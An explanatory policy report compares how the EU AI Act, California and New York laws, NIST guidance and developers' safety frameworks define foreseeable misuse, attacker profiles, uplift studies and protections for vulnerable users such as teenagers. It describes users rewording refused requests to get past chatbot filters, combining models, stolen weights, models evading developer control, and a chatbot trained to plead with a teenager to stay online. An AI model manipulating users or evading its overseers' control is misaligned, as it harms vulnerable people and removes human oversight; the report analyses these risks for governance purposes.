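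In recital 12, the European Parliament and Council explain that the ban covers providers who intend the system to produce such material. It also covers providers when the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and they have no reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. If the company's chatbot can also make pictures, the company could fall into the second group, whatever its terms prohibit and whether or not the chatbot is high-risk. A one-off image would presumably not be enough, because the outcome has to be reproducible.

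Under Recital 12, safeguards must also take account of foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". A provider should therefore expect people to reword a refused request or disguise it as an art project, but apparently need not design against someone who retrains the model. If users get past the safeguards and the provider learns of it, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures. What is reasonable depends partly on how it released the system, for example through its own website or as a download.

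The recital lists usage restrictions as a possible safeguard, along with filters and refusal training. However, safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A sentence in the terms of service is unlikely to do that alone, although consistent documents can be enough for recruitment.

### Systemic risk: effects instead of a purpose

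The Act directs providers of the most capable general-purpose models to consider the models' effects. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities (those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models), has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on the model. The impact must come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large.

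The definition of systemic risk mentions neither intended purpose nor misuse. An effect counts whether it comes from people following the instructions, people ignoring them, or a model acting in ways its developer didn't want. A developer therefore cannot rule out a systemic risk just by banning the use that causes it, because the ban matters only if it makes the harm less likely.

The graduate's request easily fits this definition if the model is good enough to help, but the recruiter's does not. One employer's unfair shortlist has no significant impact on the EU market. Even if thousands of employers used the same model and rejected the same kinds of people, the risk might not be specific to the most advanced capabilities, since much weaker models can also rank CVs. The definition is broader than Article 3(13) because it ignores intended purpose, but much narrower in the size and type of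 harm it covers.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 3(65) doesn't explain how a developer should find out which effects are foreseeable. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which covers systemic risks in its chapter on safety and security. Providers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although signing is not conclusive proof. The legal duties behind the code have applied since August 2025, more than two years before those in Article 9.

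For each systemic risk it identifies, a developer writes scenarios in which the risk "might materialise". In one scenario, a graduate with laboratory training might get stuck at a particular step and ask the chatbot for help. "Might materialise" is a lower bar than reasonable foreseeability, so the developer shouldn't leave out a scenario merely because it seems unlikely. The developer then does threat modelling, which the Code calls risk modelling, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be as rough as "moderate" or as precise as a range of percentages and a range of damages in euros.

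The Code leaves the developer considerable freedom here. It calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios in "appropriate" detail, and it gives figures for the skill and budget of hackers who might try to steal a model but not of people who might misuse one. The developer also sets the criteria for acceptable risk, normally as measurable tiers of capability.

The report the developer has to write is more useful for an outside check. The developer sends it before release to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. It describes how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it. Under Measure 7.3, it also explains the developer's "uncertainties and assumptions" about how people will use the model and build it into other systems.

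Expected use is different from intended purpose. A company whose terms exclude anyone under 18 can truthfully say that it intends its chatbot for adults, but if it knows that teenagers use the chatbot regularly, an honest description of expected use has to include them. The Code applies only to systemic risks, so developers don't have to report every conversation that upsets a user, but the Code lists public mental health among the risks they should consider.

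Developers must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing the model would no longer hold. Unlike a list of prohibited uses, this requires a company to predict how its own argument might fail. It might argue, for example, that its chatbot gives the graduate little practical help because the chatbot cannot operate specialist design software. The obvious condition is that somebody connects it to such software, in which case the company has to update the report. The company must also update the report if the model's use or integrations change enough to undermine its case. For its most capable models, it must generally send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

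Appendix 3.2 applies the same approach to tests. Evaluators must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the misusers in the relevant scenario. The tests must also match the expected context of use, including the model's tools and the software that lets it work through a task in stages. Testing the bare chatbot would not be enough if customers will run it with web search and a program that checks its calculations.

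The expected context covers integrations that the developer is planning or considering. It also covers integrations already in use for similar models, if the developer knows of them and "cannot exclude a similar use" of its own model. Article 3(13) lets a provider leave out misuse that is not reasonably foreseeable, whereas under the Code a developer must consider a known use of a rival's model unless it can rule out a similar use of its own. This resembles the Third Circuit's reference to the general experience of an industry in the fertiliser case, but the Code's test depends only on what the developer knows. A company that pays no attention to its competitors' customers would have less to test, although the Code suggests market analyses and incident databases as sources of information.

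A similar weakness affects the exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A developer can skip some of the work, including outside evaluation, if it does not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario for the new model, so a developer that thinks of fewer scenarios would have less to do. Samwald and colleagues reduce this problem by also requiring that the new model score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a small margin, and that no known difference between the models could foreseeably increase the risk.

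Outsiders will struggle to judge how well any of this works. The AI Office receives the full report, but a developer publishes only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code does not guarantee that the summary will include the assumptions about users, which are among the most informative parts of the report.

### California: foreseeable, material and very large

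SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier model developers. Its central term, "catastrophic risk", means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above a fixed size. The enacted text, as archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not use the terms "misuse" or "reasonably foreseeable".

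The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of three ways: giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

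Of the three users, only the graduate could create such a risk. The single-incident requirement excludes the 15-year-old. If a chatbot contributed to sixty deaths in sixty unrelated conversations, the total would exceed the threshold, but no single incident would come near it. An unfair ranking of job applicants is even further from meeting the definition.

The law also excludes information that anyone can already find in much the same form somewhere "other than a foundation model". If the graduate could find the same answer in a textbook, the chatbot's answer does not count. Without the condition about foundation models, each developer could point to a competitor's chatbot as proof that its own made no difference.

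California's legislators did not define "foreseeable" or "material", or say who must be able to foresee the risk. Because the developer makes the assessment, in practice it is the first to decide these questions. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, must publish a framework that describes how it defines the thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities. The legislators set the number of casualties that makes a catastrophe, but left developers to decide which test results suggest that a model could cause one. Developers must then follow their own frameworks and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

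California also requires every frontier developer, large or not, to publish its model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. These statements inform the public but don't affect which risks count as catastrophic, so a developer gains nothing by describing its model narrowly. In the EU, such statements can decide whether the high-risk rules apply.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. The original bill covered "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces this with California's definition of catastrophic risk almost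 word for word, including the three ways a model can be involved and the exclusion for public information. It adds that a fall in a company's share value is not property damage.

New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, whereas California requires them to describe their approach. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. Neither law now requires developers to explain which users and misuses they had in mind when they set their thresholds, but this office could, in principle, ask them to.

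Under New York's RAISE Act, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Because the developer writes the framework, a cautious company might promise less to reduce its risk of violating it. The Act gives injured people no right to sue under it, and the developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

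### The tests side by side

| Law | What must be foreseeable | To whom | At what scale | Who writes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (Annex III from 2 December 2027) | Use outside the intended purpose, through human behaviour or other systems | The provider, by what it could reasonably expect | No minimum; harm to one applicant can count | Legislators define misuse; the provider lists the misuses and first judges the remaining risk |
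| AI Act, ban on intimate images and child abuse material (since 2 December 2026) | A reproducible output, allowing for misuse and simple workarounds | The provider | No minimum number of victims | Legislators; the state of the art determines which safeguards are adequate |
| AI Act, systemic risk, with the Code of Practice | Negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or society, whatever the purpose | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | Significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale | Legislators define the risk; the Code sets the procedure; the developer writes the scenarios and risk tiers |
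| California, SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | A material risk that the model contributes to a catastrophe in one of three ways | Not stated; the developer makes the assessment | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Legislators set the scale; large developers set the capability thresholds |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same as in California | Not stated; the developer makes the assessment | The same as in California, with lost share value excluded | The same as in California, plus a state office that can add rules |

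## Malicious users: the attackers that safety frameworks plan for

California and New York let large developers decide which attackers to consider when they test for catastrophic risks. In their safety frameworks, developers describe a threat actor, an assumed attacker with a certain amount of skill, money, time and access, and rarely use the term "foreseeable misuse". They then assess how much more this attacker could do with the model than with other available tools, a difference they call uplift.

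Some frameworks use the word "foreseeable". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and EU rules, covers "foreseeable and material risks", much as the Californian statute does. But developers mostly decide which malicious users count as foreseeable when they choose their threat actors. For example, a science graduate who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon affects the release decision only if the framework includes someone like them.

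### Whom the developers have in mind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed profiles of attackers. Its version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The upper threshold concerns well-resourced teams seeking new kinds of weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. To reach this threshold, a model has to replace a world-class specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise need to recruit. According to a footnote, the comparison is with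 a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

The lower threshold in Anthropic's table depends on whether help is significant, but the table includes no baseline for judging this, such as a library, a search engine or an earlier chatbot.

Anthropic names attackers backed by leading states only at its highest threshold, which covers models that can automate the work of top research teams. At that threshold, it recommends that developers also guard against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

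In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It measures the assistance against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT. At the next level, Critical, the attacker is an expert developing a highly dangerous new threat. A model can also reach Critical if it can carry out the whole process through connected equipment, with no skilled person involved. OpenAI gives no figures for the attackers' money or time. It describes the danger at the High level as terrorism by non-state actors, so it evidently did not have government weapons programmes in mind.

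OpenAI uses the same novice in its *Frontier Governance Framework* but counts much smaller incidents as severe harm there. That document includes incidents with more than 50 deaths, much as California's law does, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that kills sixty people presumably takes less help than one that kills five thousand, so a model might be useful for the smaller attack before it reaches a threshold set for the larger one. AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also finds it unclear which capability the High threshold for biology refers to.

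Google's equivalent threshold is met when a model gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a baseline without generative AI. In April 2026, Google added a lower threshold for attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. Google gives no figure for "medium resourced", so it is unclear how to classify a wealthy amateur or a badly paid virologist.

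Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* pairs each kind of attacker with a kind of weapon. It matches small cells with low or moderate skills to known weapons of medium impact, well-resourced groups of highly skilled people to high-impact weapons, and a group with extensive resources to new biological weapons. Meta considers both state and non-state attackers, and its baseline is the tools that exist without general-purpose AI. It keeps the individual steps of its scenarios private, so outsiders cannot see how much money or skill it assumes at each step.

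xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) has no such profiles. The company, now called SpaceXAI, refers to "less sophisticated actors" and to well-resourced ones, including advanced persistent threats, which are hacker groups, often state-backed, that stay inside a target's systems for long periods. For weapons, it relies heavily on what users reveal. Its models apply heightened safeguards when a prompt demonstrates an intent to develop or use a weapon of mass destruction. This would catch a graduate who announces a plan. One who presents each question as coursework would have to get past xAI's topic filters, which do not depend on a confession.

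### Official profiles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology offers a menu of attackers in NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines. For chemical and biological risks, it suggests three non-state profiles:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possibly access to suitable facilities
- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a PhD in a relevant field
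- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources.

NIST treats states separately because they often have expert scientists, specialised facilities and strategic aims. It also suggests assessing each attacker's scientific experience, available time, ability to acquire materials, and ability to use AI models. The last includes getting round safeguards and retraining a model on private data. This criterion is useful because someone with very little laboratory skill can still be very good at manipulating chatbots. The companies' thresholds for biological weapons describe scientific skill or resources, but not skill with AI models.

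The guidelines are a second draft from January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's regulatory tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, records that the consultation closed on 15 March 2025 and gives the status as "processing consultation". It lists no final version.

The EU's Code of Practice has the most precise attacker profile, though only for hackers who might steal a model. It requires developers to protect their models against "non-state external threats", meaning roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on an operation.

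| Profile | Skill | Money and time | Access | Baseline | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated | The product or stolen weights | Not stated | Leading states and insiders, who appear at a higher threshold |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Recent PhDs from leading universities | Millions of dollars; time not stated | The product or stolen weights | Best AI models of 2023 | Leading states and insiders, who appear at a higher threshold |
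| OpenAI, High | Basic relevant technical background | Not stated | Not stated | Tools of 2021 | States; experts |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no skilled person at all | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Experts pursuing known threats |
| Google | "Low to medium resourced" | No figures | The product or stolen weights | No generative AI | Highly resourced actors |
| Meta | Low or moderate for small cells; high for well-resourced groups | No figures | Closed or downloadable models | No general-purpose AI | No type of attacker by name |
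| xAI | "Less sophisticated" to state-level | No figures | Mainly the product | Not stated | No type of attacker by name |
| NIST draft | Limited, or PhD level; varied in an organised group | From limited resources to "some funding" | Possibly laboratories, for the organised group | Existing tools, including AI models | States, which NIST treats separately |
| Code of Practice, theft only | About ten experienced professionals | Up to EUR 1 million; several months | From outside the company | Not applicable | States and insiders, by definition |

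### Misusing a product and stealing a model

The graduate has an account and tries to get forbidden answers out of the chatbot. The ten hackers want the model's weights, so that they can run it without the company's filters. NIST calls the graduate's attack unauthorised use and the hackers' attack unauthorised access. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' frameworks, also lists the security of model weights separately from safeguards on deployed models.

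A developer can therefore plan for two quite different attackers of the same model. Google explains in its framework that the low to medium resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. Google refers here to OC3, the research institute RAND's class for capable criminal hackers. Google recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state hackers, but not the stronger levels designed to resist states. It accepts that states might be interested in models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, but thinks that even for these models, tighter security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

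This reasoning works if thieves keep the weights they steal. If a criminal group posted stolen weights online, the graduate could download a model with no filters and would not need any hacking skill. Google recognises that a leak could give threat actors access to dangerous capabilities, which is a reason to base security levels on the most capable likely thief, regardless of who eventually uses the model. Users can also get the weights without theft when a company publishes them, as Meta has done with some models.

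Insiders are an awkward case because they already have access. Google says that background checks, access restrictions and similar baseline controls are adequate against employees who might misuse a model, at least for the weapons, hacking and manipulation risks it tracks. According to its change log, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. ASL-3 was the stricter of the two sets of protections it was then using or preparing to use. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Its 2026 policy covers insiders again, but only at the highest threshold.

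### How a profile becomes a test

An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who do not. NIST points out that many tasks don't divide neatly into a human part and an AI part, so the only direct way to measure performance is to watch the person and the AI work together. Such studies are slow and expensive, so developers start with cheaper tests, such as automated sets of science questions. A model that fails easy questions is unlikely to be much help with a hard project. Passing is less conclusive, and OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish one.

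The attacker profile determines whom a study recruits. A biology graduate clearly fits OpenAI's novice profile, but a software engineer who once took a chemistry course may or may not. Very able recruits might finish the task without the model, so the model would add little. Very weak recruits might fail even with it, and the study would then miss the help that a slightly better-prepared person could get.

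Recruits also differ from attackers in more than education. They are law-abiding, work set hours and stop when the study ends. NIST warns that organisations may be unable to simulate an attacker's time, resources or specialist contacts, and that realistic imitation may be too dangerous or unethical. Researchers usually give participants a harmless task that calls for similar skills, or a single difficult step, which makes the results less direct evidence of what an attacker could do.

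Meta typically tests a version of the model without safety measures to find the upper limit of the risk before deciding which safeguards are necessary. Google assumes that attackers may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its testers do, so it tries to leave a margin. NIST similarly advises testers to account for any gap between their resources and an attacker's.

OpenAI's 2021 baseline is difficult to recreate with a control group. Researchers can forbid the group to use chatbots, but they can't easily give it the internet of 2021. Search engines now answer many questions with AI, and ordinary websites contain text that people wrote with AI help. If some of this reaches the control group, its members will do better than they could have in 2021, and researchers will underestimate how much the model helps.

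A baseline that moves with the technology creates a bigger problem, because it can miss risk that builds up over several releases. NIST advises assessors to consider the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. This is sensible for judging what one more release will change. But suppose 10 per cent of novices can complete a task with the tools of 2021, and three successive models raise the figure to 15, 22 and 33 per cent. If "meaningful" uplift means doubling the success rate, no model meets the threshold when compared with the tools available just before it. Yet the second model more than doubles the 2021 rate, and the third more than triples it. A fixed baseline catches this accumulation, as do Google's and Meta's baselines without AI.

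Google uses the moving comparison again when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. This is true of each release taken alone, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest.

Finally, developers have to decide how much uplift is too much. Their thresholds use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantially" without a number. In practice, the decision often depends on what the company can rule out. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, it still treated the model as High and activated the safeguards for that level.

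### Two uplift studies

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and published the results in the model's system card. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use basic internet resources, and another group also had the model without its safeguards. Graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25 per cent, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold, and released it with the stricter protections.

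The groups were small and the scores varied widely between participants. Someone can also write a good plan without being able to carry it out, because laboratory work depends on practical habits that people learn by doing it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked through a series of laboratory tasks, one group with the internet and AI models and the other with the internet alone. The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2 per cent of the AI group achieved, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, so the models gave no detectable advantage.

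The results for individual tasks were less clear. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in a task where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have slightly reduced people's chance of success, made no difference or greatly increased it. Because only a handful of people in either group finished the sequence, the main comparison could have detected only a large effect.

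Anthropic's trial suggests that a model can greatly improve a beginner's plan, but Hong and colleagues found that beginners with AI still mostly failed in the lab. A developer that measured only written plans would probably overestimate how dangerous a model makes a beginner. But Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and far more capable ones have come out since, so their result is weak evidence about a model released at the end of 2026.

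### The graduate under two profiles

Suppose the graduate has a biology degree, one summer of laboratory experience, a few thousand euros in savings and no accomplices. They want to produce a known agent and keep getting stuck. Before releasing the chatbot, its developer runs a study with recruits who resemble the graduate. On a harmless task of similar difficulty, 5 per cent succeed with ordinary search and 25 per cent with the chatbot.

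This case closely fits OpenAI's novice profile because the graduate has a basic relevant background, the threat is known, and the chatbot multiplies the success rate by five. OpenAI would have good reason to treat the model as High and would need strong safeguards before releasing it. Anthropic's lower threshold would probably lead to the same decision, since the graduate's degree is the example Anthropic gives.

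The company then tests the same chatbot under Anthropic's upper profile. It recruits a well-funded team with recent PhDs and sets a much harder problem that would normally require a world-class specialist. The team makes no more progress with the chatbot than it did with the AI models of 2023, so the chatbot does not reach this threshold. If this were the framework's only threshold, the company could release the chatbot without special protection against weapons work, even though the chatbot made people like the graduate five times as likely to succeed in the earlier test.

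Both tests involve the same model and the same graduate. The verdict changes because the second attacker already has the help the chatbot can give and needs something beyond it. A sound framework therefore needs one attacker profile near the bottom of the skill range, where a modest amount of advice may matter most, and another near the top, where the potential harm is greatest.

Now suppose the graduate completes a PhD in a relevant field. They now match NIST's second profile, the individual with advanced expertise. They are more skilled than OpenAI's novice but have far fewer resources than Anthropic's well-resourced team. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers experts who develop something new, so it doesn't cover this expert, who wants a known agent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts a model that provides "minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of its three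 tiers for these weapons.

This gap may matter less than it appears to, because the safeguards a company installs with novices in mind also apply to experts. The attacker profile mainly determines whether the company turns the safeguards on, but it also affects how strong they have to be. At its upper threshold, Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to bypass reliably. An expert can ask narrow, ordinary-sounding questions and combine the answers, and safeguards tested only on novices' clumsy requests may not catch these questions.

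Stricter filters also hinder legitimate work, because most biology graduates who ask about laboratory work are doing their jobs. SpaceXAI argues that refusing routine biological work hampers outbreak detection, and rates this risk as equal to that of aiding malicious use. That rating is hard to justify for the most dangerous requests, where one mistake could kill thousands of people, but the complaint is reasonable for ordinary ones. Anthropic exempts trusted users from some filters. A hospital laboratory might qualify, but a graduate writing from a personal account would not.

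### Fixed profiles and real attackers

A fixed attacker profile limits what a developer can argue after seeing its test results. A company that promises only to prevent "malicious use" can dismiss a worrying score by deciding that the participants were unusually clever. That is harder if it has already written down that the attacker has a science degree and that the baseline is 2021. Outsiders can compare the profile with the people the company recruited. Profiles also keep testing manageable, since nobody can test a model with every combination of skills and funding.

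Companies can change which attackers their frameworks plan for. According to its change log, Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" with weapons development. The table in the July 2026 policy has no such threshold. Its closest equivalent is the well-resourced team, which Anthropic revised in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". The change may well be an improvement, as Anthropic says it wants to focus on teams that are realistic for actual attackers, but results from before and after it are not directly comparable.

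The main objection is that real attackers don't fit these categories. The graduate might have a cousin with money and an online acquaintance who is good at getting past chatbots' filters. A study that recruits lone graduates will underestimate what such a group can do. Attackers can also combine tools. One company's chatbot might explain the theory, a second might troubleshoot, and a downloaded model might answer whatever the others refuse. Because each developer would measure only the uplift from its own product, none would measure the combined uplift.

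Attackers can also keep trying for longer than any study lasts. A study counts a participant who hasn't succeeded after eight weeks as a failure, but a determined person can spend two years on the same problem. NIST adds that a model's help may persuade someone to start a complicated project they would otherwise have given up on, by making it look manageable or removing the need for collaborators. Tests of skill cannot detect this psychological effect.

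Developers have little data on past chemical and biological attacks to check their attacker profiles against, so the profiles depend heavily on expert judgement. NIST notes that this lack of data makes even the baseline risk hard to estimate. There is more evidence in cybersecurity, and it gives developers a reason to include states in the profiles. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used advanced AI agents at several stages of their operations. Developers have also described such cases in their threat intelligence reports.

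Leaving states out is easier to defend for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. A government with its own laboratories and virologists gains little from a chatbot's help, and NIST accepts that the added risk is smaller where an attacker would probably succeed anyway. A skilled hacking team can still gain a great deal, because AI agents let it attack many more targets at once. Companies therefore shouldn't apply an attacker profile designed for biology to cybersecurity unchanged. OpenAI doesn't define the attacker in cybersecurity consistently. Its *Preparedness Framework* names no attacker at the High threshold, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the same capability as uplift to "small organizations".

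Developers can deal with some of these objections without giving up profiles. They can test two or three similar profiles and report how much the result changes. They can also make the task easier for their testers than it would be for an attacker, which NIST recommends for red teams, the people a developer asks to break its safeguards. If a red team has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can give it extra access to the model or divide a long task into shorter ones. Safeguards that hold under these conditions give better grounds for confidence than safeguards tested only against a few graduates working alone.

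Adjustments of this kind don't help once a model can do most of the work itself. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, after rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A model can reach Critical by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a user gives it only a goal. Anyone can type a goal, so it matters little whether the user of such a model is a graduate, a novice or a professional hacker.

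## Children and other vulnerable users

Attacker profiles describe people who want to harm others, so they leave out users who are more likely to come to harm than to cause it, such as a 15-year-old in distress. Developers plan for these users mainly through minimum ages, special rules for teenagers and tests of how a model responds to somebody in trouble. How much of this the law requires depends partly on whether a teenager counts as a user of a chatbot that bans teenagers.

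### Lasting traits and passing states

Vulnerability can be a lasting trait, such as youth or a disability, or a passing state. Among these states, chatbot developers are most concerned about suicidal crisis, delusion and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Product safety texts such as Guide 51 mostly cover lasting traits.

Developers have time to notice a lasting trait, such as being under 18. Clues such as questions about homework add up, and an identity document can confirm the user's age. A crisis, by contrast, can begin a year after sign-up and end within days. People with delusions don't usually describe them as delusions. Dependence develops through use of the chatbot, so no check at registration could find it.

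Developers can easily foresee that some users will be in crisis, but not which ones. Suppose one user in a thousand is in crisis in a given week, and a filter catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. With 100 million users, the filter flags 90,000 people in crisis and misses 10,000. It also flags 999,000 people who are not, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. The share of correct flags is even lower for rarer conditions. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, conversations with signs of psychosis or mania are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

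The 15-year-old is vulnerable in both ways, and being young can make the crisis more dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) cites a warning from the American Psychological Association that teenagers tend to be less sceptical than adults about whether a bot's information is accurate and what purpose it serves.

### When a child counts as a user

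A 15-year-old might get past a chatbot's minimum age of 18 by entering a false year of birth. Jurisdictions differ on whether that teenager legally counts as a user.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers services directed to children under 13, which regulators identify by features such as subject matter, characters and advertising. COPPA also covers a general service if its operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. A general-purpose chatbot is not directed to children, and a 15-year-old is too old for either rule. If a 12-year-old entered a false birth date, COPPA would apply once the company learned the child's real age.

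Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, protects the data of everyone under 18 and applies to online services that children are likely to access. The law firm Reed Smith notes in *New draft UK ICO guidance on scope of the Children's Code* that, unlike COPPA, the Code applies to services not aimed at children if a significant number of children use them. According to Taylor Wessing's *Likely to be accessed by children*, the Code refers to children who form a "substantive and identifiable user group".

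Many companies replied that they had no significant number of child users. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Code, worried in its *LTBA guidance impact assessment* that such claims could undermine the whole scheme. It considered a numerical threshold but did not adopt one. Its guidance, *Likely to be accessed by children*, treats a number as significant if it is more than negligible, even if children are a small share of users. A chatbot with ten million British users, 1 per cent of them under 18, would have 100,000 child users. But the ICO does not extend the Code to every service that children "could theoretically access".

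The 15-year-old therefore counts under the Code if enough other teenagers use the chatbot, even if the company doesn't know about this particular user. The ban in the terms doesn't matter if children use the service in practice, as JD Supra's *Is your service likely to be accessed* explains. The false birth date probably doesn't matter either, because the ICO considers self-declared age unlikely to be enough on its own, according to Wiggin's *The ICO publishes final guidance on likely to be accessed by children*.

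The data policy think tank CIPL (2023) argued in response to the draft guidance that assessing every factor in all cases would be disproportionate, especially for essential services that both adults and children need. This objection is fair for a small company with little information about its users, but weaker for a large chatbot company that already studies how people use its product.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also refers to services likely to be accessed by children, but it deals with harmful content rather than data. As enacted, it covers search services and services on which users share content. Ofcom, the regulator, has said that a chatbot that searches the web can count as a search service, but the Act as enacted may not apply to a chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share content. A provider may conclude that children cannot access its service only if it verifies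 or estimates age well enough that children are normally kept out, and asking users to enter a birth date is not enough. If a chatbot that searches the web attracts a significant number of teenagers, its developer must assess the risks to them, including the risk from content that encourages suicide.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users may well qualify. According to Bloomberg Government, operators must warn users that the chatbot is artificial and adopt protocols that reduce the risk of suicide. The suicide protocol protects users of any age. Other duties apply only to users the operator *knows* are minors, including reminding them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI. eWeek's *Under Pressure,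 OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI did not include this reminder when it expanded its protections for teenagers in 2025.

Under SB 243, the company does not know at first that this user is 15. If the teenager later types "I'm 15", it is unclear whether the company then knows, because the message is on its computers but perhaps no employee has read it. It is also unclear whether a company knows that a user is a minor when its software estimates the chance at 80 per cent. The suicide protocol, which matters most to this teenager, doesn't depend on whether the company knows the user is a minor.

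Under an actual-knowledge test, a company can benefit from not asking users their age. The British test largely removes that benefit, but it encourages companies to check every user's age.

### Vulnerable people in EU law

Article 5(1)(b) of the *EU AI Act* (2024) prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and that materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether or not children are likely to use the system, and whether or not it is high-risk. It also covers systems that distort behaviour without the developer intending it.

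The 15-year-old's age qualifies as a vulnerability, but the company must also have exploited it. A clumsy answer to a message about self-harm is probably not exploitation. A chatbot that pleads with a teenager not to log off because its developer trained it to prolong conversations is much closer to exploitation.

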